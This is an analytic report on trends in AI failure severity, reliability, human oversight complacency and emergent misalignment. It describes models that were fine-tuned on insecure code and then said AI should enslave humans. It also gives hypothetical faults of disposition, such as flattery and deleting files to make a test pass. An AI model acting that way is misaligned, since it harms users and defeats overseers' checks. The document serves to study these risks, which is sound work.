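The study covers only ten incidents, too few to establish the true level of agreement. Kappa can also be low when two people agree most of the time, if nearly all their ratings fall at the same point on the scale. MIT found that several language models matched the reviewers' final consensus at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other. The automated ratings are therefore about as good as experts' ratings, which are themselves unreliable.

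Noise of this kind distorts counts of rare events more than it distorts averages. If raters err in both directions, many of their errors cancel out in an average over hundreds of incidents, but not in a count of the severe ones. Suppose that 2% of incidents are truly severe, and that raters recognise all of them but also mistakenly grade 3% of the milder ones as severe. The 233 incidents of 2024 would then include about five truly severe cases and seven false ones. If the true proportion doubled to 4% in 2025, that year's 362 incidents would include about 14 true cases and 10 false ones. The apparent proportion of severe incidents would rise from 4.9% to 6.9%, an increase of only about 40%, although the true proportion had doubled.

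Raters' errors can also make incidents look worse than they were. One of the tracker's preset charts uses each incident's highest rating across all types of harm. If an incident deserves the same low grade on all ten types, and each rating independently has a 10% chance of being one grade too high, the highest rating has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of being too high. And if journalists describe recent incidents in more detail than older ones, raters will find more harm in the recent ones.

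Disputed cases also make trends in severity hard to measure. One entry for 2026 concerns a deadly American air strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. Counting those deaths as the result of an AI failure, rather than of a human decision or bad intelligence, could change the year's total more than hundreds of lesser entries. When a few incidents account for much of the harm, a trend over a few years can depend on one such judgement. The incident records therefore do not establish whether AI failures have become more or less severe.

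### Driverless taxis crash less often per mile than people do

Calculating a failure rate requires data on how much a system is used, which AI companies seldom publish. Driverless taxis are the main exception, since their operators know how many miles the cars drive and American regulators require the operators to report crashes.

The most detailed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo. It counts crashes on trips without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, and compares them with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes between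 vehicles at intersections.

Errors in the benchmark seem unlikely to explain all of these large differences. Still, the researchers worked for Waymo, and they had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. Serious crashes were so rare that the 95% confidence interval for the 85% reduction ran from roughly 40% to 99%. The figures come from four cities with mostly mild winters. Waymo has driven many more miles since then, in more places.

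The study covered too few miles to show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause fewer than one death, on average, in 56.7 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than the human rate. The study also compared the cars with human drivers, not with older versions of the cars, so it is evidence that their failure rate is low but only indirect evidence that it has fallen.

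Driverless cars can also fail without crashing. Atherton's roundups include reports that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco and entered closed construction zones on freeways, and that one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. Most of these failures would not appear in a count of injury crashes.

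The crash comparison suggests that driverless cars are safer per mile than human drivers, but someone who followed only the database could easily conclude that they were becoming more dangerous. The roundup for May to July 2026 alone has seven entries about Waymo.

### AI agents succeed more often, but not consistently

Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI agents at work, so the evidence on their failure rates comes mainly from tests. One test, OSWorld, covers everyday computer tasks such as editing files and changing settings. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford's findings, reports that the success rate on OSWorld rose from 12% to about 66% in a year, which means the failure rate fell from 88% to about 34%.

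So the failure rate on a fixed set of tasks is falling, the opposite of the second claim in the list of five. But people give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and conditions outside a test are messier. According to the same summary, robots succeeded in 89.4% of tasks in one simulated test but in only 12% of household tasks.

An average success rate also doesn't show how predictable a system is. An agent that scores 66% might always succeed at two-thirds of the tasks and always fail at the rest, and users would soon learn which tasks to do themselves. Or it might have a two-thirds chance of success on every task, so the next attempt could fail even after a week of good results.

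Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer-service requests, to measure how often an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25%. The second figure would have been about 2% if each attempt had been an independent draw with a 61% chance of success, and 61% if the agent had always done the same thing, so its failures were partly predictable and partly random.

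Newer models score much higher than GPT-4o, but consistency appears to improve more slowly than average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two sets of tasks. Its measures included whether the agents gave the same result on repeated runs and whether they coped with small changes in the instructions. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

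Tests of factual accuracy also give mixed results. Stanford HAI reports that newer models correctly answered 62.6% of questions about a false belief the user states as their own, compared with 52.5% for older models. When the false belief belonged to someone else, accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. On a leaderboard that measures how often models add false information when summarising documents, the best models had error rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in one year and 1.8% to 5.4% in the next. The later list has different models, so the higher rates aren't evidence that summaries got worse, but they don't show progress either.

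The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems had generally become more reliable but still made mistakes on complex tasks, especially those with many steps.

### Long tasks fail even when each step is reliable

Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new system in 100 steps, and each step has a 99% chance of going right. If a single error spoils the result, the chance of complete success is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

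| Chance of an error at each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If developers make each step ten times as reliable, the success rate on the 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%. If the company responds by giving the agent 1,000-step jobs, the success rate falls back to 37%. The share of jobs finished would then be the same as before, despite a tenfold drop in errors per step. Each failed job would also waste ten times as much work.

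The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them, but agents often notice their own mistakes. If this one caught and repaired nine out of ten, its effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it would complete the 100-step job about 90% of the time. Checking can therefore improve reliability as much as a large improvement in the model. But if the agent deletes a live database, noticing the mistake afterwards doesn't bring the data back unless somebody kept a copy out of the agent's reach.

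Experiments confirm the general pattern. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and tested AI models on the same ones. The length of task that the leading models could finish half the time had doubled about every seven months. The length they could finish 80% of the time grew at a similar pace but was only about a fifth as long. It would have been about a third as long if every minute of work carried the same risk of an error that ruins the task. The difference suggests that some short tasks are unusually hard for AI, so a task's length is an imperfect guide to whether an agent can be trusted with it.

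Models today can handle much longer tasks than those in the study. But the gap between succeeding half the time and nearly always still matters, because people tend to notice what a system can do before they learn how reliably it does it.

### Commercial aviation became safer as it grew

A natural objection to Yampolskiy's forecast is that mature technologies usually become safer with use, as commercial flying has. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that passengers' risk of death per boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a drop of about 39 times. Passenger numbers grew only roughly tenfold between the mid-1970s and 2019, so fewer people died even though far more flew.

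Flying became safer even though modern airliners fly further, carry more automation and land in worse weather than those of 1970. Aviation is therefore a counterexample to any general rule that more capable machines must do more harm. Whether AI will also become safer as it grows more capable depends on why flying did.

Regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers, and the design then changes slowly. Airlines know how many flights they operate. Independent investigators examine serious accidents, publish the causes and recommend changes that apply to every aircraft of that type. Pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment, so investigators also learn from events that hurt nobody. MIT's researchers credit incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, and built their tracker partly in the hope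 of similar improvements in AI.

Driverless taxis meet several of these conditions. They do one job in a limited area, their mileage is known, and regulators can order or oversee recalls. In June 2026, a driverless car from the company Zoox entered a fire scene hidden by smoke, which led to a recall over how the cars detect heavy smoke. Aviation works in a similar way. These conditions probably help explain why the best evidence of a low failure rate in AI comes from driverless taxis.

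General-purpose models meet far fewer of these conditions. Developers replace them every few months, and customers use them in ways nobody has tested. The AI Act and a California law require developers to report some incidents, but Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical ones qualify. More than a third of the incidents reported since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, so nobody can tell that developer what went wrong. Stanford HAI also found that companies disclosed less in 2025 than the year before. Average scores on a transparency index for large-model developers fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, with major gaps in information about the effects of models after release.

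An AI developer who finds a fault can test a corrected model on thousands of cases overnight and then update every copy, while an airline may need years to refit a fleet. If developers heard about more of their systems' failures, they might learn faster than the aviation industry did, although a faulty update would spread just as quickly.

Aviation also differs from AI in how bad the worst case can be. The deadliest accident between airliners, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and one crash can't destroy much more than the aircraft involved and whatever lies beneath them. Because the harm from any one crash is limited, aviation can reduce nearly all of its risk by making accidents rarer. The most harm one AI model could cause rises with the number and importance of the roles that depend on it. Nuclear power may be the better comparison for a model in many critical roles, because its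 accidents also became rarer but a few of them accounted for most of the total cost.

### What experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, is the largest recent attempt to estimate future harm from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause by late 2030.

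The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments continued as before. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to democracy. Assuming practical and cost-effective precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

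Many of these are risks of misuse or of social change. Weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%, require someone to use AI as a weapon. "Dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%, combines malicious users, misaligned systems and technical failures. Of the five risks that experts rated most severe, the closest to an AI failure is false or misleading information that AI systems generate inadvertently. Experts gave it a 12.8% chance of catastrophe (confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%).

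These percentages are averages of personal beliefs and, according to the study, aren't calibrated frequencies. They also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The probabilities for the 18 risks also can't be added up to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same event could fall under several headings and the risks are likely to be correlated.

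The survey didn't cover whether failures are becoming more severe. But the estimate of a 10% chance of a million deaths or a $100 billion loss within five years implies that many experts expect the worst cases to exceed almost anything in today's incident databases. They gave this estimate while AI systems were becoming more reliable by most tests.

The experts seemed less sure how much to worry about overreliance on AI. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth of the 24 risks when each expert could name three top concerns, but twentieth for severity, which only experts in each area rated.

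## Do people hand over more, and check less, as AI becomes more reliable?

Failure rates on fixed tasks are falling, but the harm from a failure depends on what people let an AI system do and whether anyone catches its mistakes. Greater reliability can change both. A company whose AI agent has handled test databases for months without trouble may give it access to a live one, and staff who have approved hundreds of correct actions may stop checking them closely. When the agent makes a rare mistake, the people who used to do the work by hand may be out of practice.

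### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described much of this problem in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate a plant because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

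Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth, published in 1950, as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. But operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also mentioned a concern that later generations of operators would lack the manual experience that the automated plants of her time relied on. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training.

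Her paper relies on scattered evidence, but later experiments support parts of its argument. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simulated flying task while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers noticed far fewer of these missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did well when monitoring was their only job, so the problem was partly that they had other things to do, as do most people who supervise AI at work.

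Specialists over-rely on AI advice too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 46%.

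### Experienced users give AI agents more freedom

Coding agents provide the best data on how people supervise AI over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time of the study, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

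The agent's longest stretches of work without a break also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds. The rise was gradual, with no jump at each new model, so better models probably don't explain all of it.

Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's researchers think that people switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This kind of supervision can work well for mistakes that unfold slowly, such as rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it doesn't help when a single command deletes a database. The researchers estimated that 0.8% of the nearly one million actions they sampled from customers' own agents were irreversible.

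People also supervised AI less on harder tasks. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. This may be partly because people don't want to approve hundreds of small steps.

These data are limited because they come from one company, whose own model did the classifying. The comparison between new and experienced users may also exaggerate how much people change, because those who trusted the agent from the start are probably more likely to reach 750 sessions. Still, manual approval was the default during the study, so users who approved everything automatically had generally chosen at some point to check less.

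### Approval can become a habit

Figures Anthropic published six months later suggest that many people who do review each action are not really checking it. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they do object when a decision seems worth their time.

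The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. But the fall from 17% to 5% fits the older research on vigilance, and low stakes alone don't easily explain it, because the stakes were just as low at the start of the session.

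Whether poor review can cancel out an improvement in the AI depends on how good the review was before. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions:

| Situation | Dangerous actions proposed | Share caught | Dangerous actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, careful reviewer | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Original agent, habitual approval | 10 | 14% | 8.6 |
| Agent with a tenth of the errors, habitual approval | 1 | 5% | 0.95 |

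The third agent is ten times as reliable as the first, but the expected harm to the company using it is only 5% lower. Compared with the second row, harm falls by about nine-tenths even though review has become worse. Complacency should do the most damage in fields where review used to be good, because people whose checks never caught much lose little by giving them up. If the company in the third row also moves the agent to work where a mistake does ten times as much harm, its expected harm is 9.5 times that of the first row.

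Checking less can be sensible. If a review costs $5 of someone's time and catches half of all errors, and each error costs $10,000, then reviewing saves money only when errors occur more than once in 1,000 actions. If each error costs $1 million, it saves money whenever they occur more than once in 100,000. Users can estimate the error rate from experience, but they learn much less about how much the worst error would cost, since most of them will never see it. Someone who has had 750 good sessions therefore has good reason to think that errors are rare, but not that an error would cost little.

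### Doctors found fewer growths after getting used to AI

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious areas during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared more than 1,400 colonoscopies performed without AI at Polish clinics, some from before the clinics introduced such software and some from after doctors had begun using it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

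The 95% confidence interval for the fall in detection runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be quite small or very large. Exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. After the software arrived, clinics may have used it more for some kinds of patient than others, or doctors may have been busier in the later period. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

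The fall also happened within months among experienced doctors, which seems quick for a real loss of skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to point things out, a habit that could wear off after a few weeks without it. A doctor who trained with AI from the beginning might never have learned to search unaided, and a before-and-after study of experienced doctors can't measure that.

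Patients could still be better off overall. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) notes that numerous trials have found that AI increases adenoma detection while it is switched on. Suppose it adds six percentage points to the original 28.4% detection rate, and that doctors without it now manage only 22.4%. The clinic's average rate is then higher than before as long as the software runs for more than half of its examinations. But when the software is down, patients get a lower detection rate than they did before the clinic bought it.

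To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Clinics could likewise schedule some examinations without AI. Those patients might be examined less thoroughly, so the clinic would risk some harm now to limit the harm from a later failure.

### Utah's AI prescriptions get less review as they succeed

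In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues prescriptions to new patients. Nolla Health runs the pilot through an app for adults with mild or moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system chooses from a fixed set of treatments that go on the skin.

*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes how human review of an AI system's prescriptions decreases in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, physicians review only a 10% sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a human. To advance, the company needs written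 approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no serious adverse events.

Accounts of the schedule differ. Lund reports at least weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly sampling in the third, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews and weekly sampling. The company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients, bringing the total to about 600 instead of 500.

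A rare error could easily get through this process. Suppose the system makes a harmful mistake in one in 1,000 prescriptions, each patient gets one prescription, and physicians recognise every mistake they review. Suppose also that the second stage ends with the 500th patient and the third has 100 new prescriptions a week for 40 weeks.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Chance that reviewers see at least one such error | When a physician sees it |
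|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 10% | Before the patient gets the prescription |
| Up to the 500th patient | 400 | 33% | Within about a day or a week |
| The next 4,000 patients | 400 | 33% | After 100 weeks on average |

There is a 61% chance that no such error occurs among the first 500 patients, in which case full review ends before anyone has seen one. During the third stage, the system would make about four of these errors, but there is a two-in-three chance that none would be in the sample. Reviewers would find an average of one per 10,000 prescriptions issued. At 100 prescriptions a week, the average wait would be 100 weeks, almost twice the length of the pilot.

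If the service grew to 1,000 prescriptions a week, the average wait would drop to ten weeks, but the number of patients affected would stay the same, because with a 10% sample an average of ten errors occur for each one that reviewers see. Reviewing the sample weekly instead of monthly would shorten the delay for errors in the sample, but reviewers would still miss the other nine. If physicians recognised only half of the errors in the sample, an average of 20 would occur by the time they caught the first.

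The conditions for advancing are also too loose to detect errors this rare. A system could pass the 95% test with five disagreements among 100 patients, and the test counts a different choice of cream the same as a dangerous mistake. Even if none of the first 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about one in 170 at a 95% confidence level.

Mistakes can also be discovered outside the sample. Patients have weekly check-ins and can message a physician, and Fadul said that those who don't improve go to a clinician, so an error that causes a rash would probably be discovered within days or weeks. The 100-week figure applies to errors that neither the patient nor the system notices, such as treating another condition that happens to clear up slowly. Fadul also mentioned more than 10,000 test cases before the launch. If physicians checked them carefully and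 the test patients resembled the real ones, an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would have appeared about ten times.

Limiting which treatments are allowed matters even more. An acne cream from an approved list can do only so much harm, so light review may be reasonable. A similar review schedule would be more dangerous for riskier drugs. Utah has another pilot, run by the company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If an error affects one in 1,000 patients, this schedule has a 71% chance of catching it at least once, compared with Nolla's 39%, but still a 29% chance of missing it.

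The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to such schedules in a letter to the state, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But even with continuous review, physicians who approve hundreds of correct prescriptions in a row may become as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. A program could guard against this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue and measuring how many the physicians catch.

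### The strike on a school in Minab

Military targeting has much higher stakes. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

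The cause is in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

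If officers approved the Minab target because they had come to trust the system, the strike would be an example of complacency in a role with extreme stakes. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer using the same records might also have approved the strike, and the main fault would lie with whoever maintained the records. Both explanations could be true, since people who trust a system are less likely to ask how old its data are.

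The pace of the attack doesn't show whether human review had become less thorough. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 25 teams working in parallel would have had 36 minutes for each target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. To find out, investigators would need to know how long people spent on this target, what they saw, and how often they had rejected the system's earlier suggestions.

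### Does slow adoption prevent the problem?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that people will quickly hand critical work to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from adoption across the economy, which they expect to take decades, as it did with electricity. They argue that adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and customers demand evidence of safety. They also think reckless companies can lose out in the market. Among driverless-car companies, Uber and Cruise had poor safety records and gave up, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

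Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when independent researchers examined it in use. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason why adoption in medicine is slow, but hospitals had already adopted the tool by the time the researchers found the problem.

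Medicine in 2026 mostly fits their argument. Utah started with acne, and Doctronic has advanced slowly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months after Doctronic's launch, clinicians still had to approve every prescription renewal, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company was still in its first phase after publishing five months of results.

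But Utah had to relax its ordinary rules to allow these pilots. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic in April, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot also raises the question of whether its system is a medical device that needs federal review. Safety demands have slowed adoption in Utah, but officials can loosen these demands if they want shorter waits and cheaper care.

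Software development has moved much faster. Anthropic's economic researchers report that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. In other fields, the pace is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In Anthropic's February study, software accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Some of the agents' actions involved medical records or responses to fires, though the researchers could not tell whether these were real or tests.

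Their argument is strongest for products that need approval for a particular dangerous job. People can use a general system for critical work without that approval. Nolla needed the state's permission to prescribe acne cream, but a hospital programmer may not need anyone's permission to have a coding agent repair the software that schedules operations.

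## Can one fault in a general system appear in unrelated tasks?

A hospital might use one general model to answer patients' letters, repair its scheduling software and prepare insurance claims, though staff in each department would see a separate tool with its own name. An outage at the company that runs the model would stop all three jobs at once. It is less obvious whether a model that is still running could go wrong in all three for the same reason, and the answer depends on what the jobs share.

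### What the roles of one model have in common

A model produces every answer using the same *weights*, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. It has no separate medical part that engineers could replace, so training that changes its answers about medicine can also change its answers about software.

The roles also share *training signals*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text, train it on examples of good answers, and then score answers it writes. This further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. If one signal counts for too much, it can skew answers on any subject.

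*Standing instructions* are text that a developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. They affect fewer roles than the weights do because each company can write its own. Developers can also rewrite them within hours. *Updates* affect many roles at once because a new version replaces the old one for all customers who have not arranged to keep it.

A company can also *fine-tune* a model by training a copy of it further on the company's own examples. A fault introduced this way stays in that copy. If a hospital fine-tunes its model badly, all three of its tools may go wrong, but a bank that uses the original model will not be affected.

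### Errors of knowledge and faults of disposition

A model makes an *error of knowledge* when it has a fact wrong or lacks it. A *fault of disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way whatever the subject, such as flattering people or taking reckless shortcuts. Most facts matter to only a few tasks, but a tendency can appear in any task that allows the behavior.

| Fault | Patients' letters | Scheduling software | Insurance claims |
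|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for one drug | Wrong advice about that drug | No effect | Wrong entries in claims for that drug |
| Flattery | Agrees with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis | Approves a programmer's faulty design | Accepts a doctor's inflated estimate of costs |
| Recklessness | Replies without checking the patient's record | Deletes files to make a test pass | Submits claims that nobody has approved |

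The boundary between errors of knowledge and faults of disposition is blurred. A model that miscounts leap years has a fact wrong, but the error could affect any task that involves dates. Overconfidence is a disposition, and it makes errors of knowledge worse because the model states a wrong drug dose as confidently as a correct one.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model's mistakes cluster. If several questions depend on the same piece of knowledge, a model should tend to get them right or wrong together. Ali found no detectable clustering within one model when each answer was sampled independently. Clustering appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt. So a model's chance errors in one job probably don't coincide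 with its chance errors in another, unless the two jobs share more than the model's weights. But the method relies on variation between runs, so it can't detect constant errors, such as a model getting the same ten questions wrong every time.

### Training on insecure code changed answers about other subjects

The best-known evidence that a narrow fault can spread comes from an experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without comments or warnings. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

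The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were "misaligned", meaning broadly harmful or hostile to people. The model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate rose to about 50%. This pattern, in which training on one narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated ones, is known as *emergent misalignment*.

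To find out which part of the training mattered, Betley and colleagues trained three other groups of models for comparison. They trained one group on secure code and another to stop refusing harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but with examples in which the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. None of these models misbehaved in a similar way. The third comparison is the most informative because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed. The researchers suggest that the models learned something from the assistant's apparent intent as well as from the code.

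Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers asked the fine-tuned models to answer in the form of computer code, and they appeared even in some models that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences generated by a copy of the model that had been instructed to be "evil". The sequences included many numbers such as 666 and 911. The resulting model misbehaved most when a question had the same layout as the training examples. If a hospital used the same model to write code and letters to patients, a fault of this kind could therefore be common in the code and rare in the letters, and someone who tested only the letters might miss it.

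These percentages come from eight questions that the researchers selected, with another copy of GPT-4o grading the answers, so they are not failure rates in ordinary use. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

### Why would the fault spread?

Researchers disagree about why a fault can appear in unrelated tasks, and their explanations have different implications for a model with many roles. One view is that language models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on harmful answers strengthens a malicious one. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. If this view is right, the fault should appear in nearly every role.

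The loss of earlier safety training can't fully explain emergent misalignment, because Betley and colleagues also produced it in a model that had never had safety training. If further training erased part of a model's safety training, the model would return to its earlier behavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with versions from before any safety training, question by question. On the paper's two larger sets of questions, the correlation between the harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned and earlier versions averaged about 0.3, which would account for only about 9% of the variation between questions.

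Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation, in which a model applies what it has learned to similar cases. They took 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and used the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning to measure how close each question was to the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more harmful answers to the closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models without the harmful training. The relationship is probably weaker for single questions, because they averaged over groups of similar questions and used whichever layer gave the best fit.

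They also rewrote training examples in a different format, such as turning bad medical advice into computer code with the same content. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also challenged the idea that all such models share one internal "direction" of misalignment. In one model, the directions after medical and financial training were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but the directions after medical and insecure-code training were almost unrelated, at −0.04.

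If Li and colleagues are right, developers could partly predict where a fault will spread. A model that has learned to give patients bad advice would be more likely to give customers bad financial advice than to write faulty software. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a different method. A model's internal activity in response to a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards. Other causes may also contribute, but both results suggest that a fault does not affect every role equally.

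### Models with the same score misbehave in different ways

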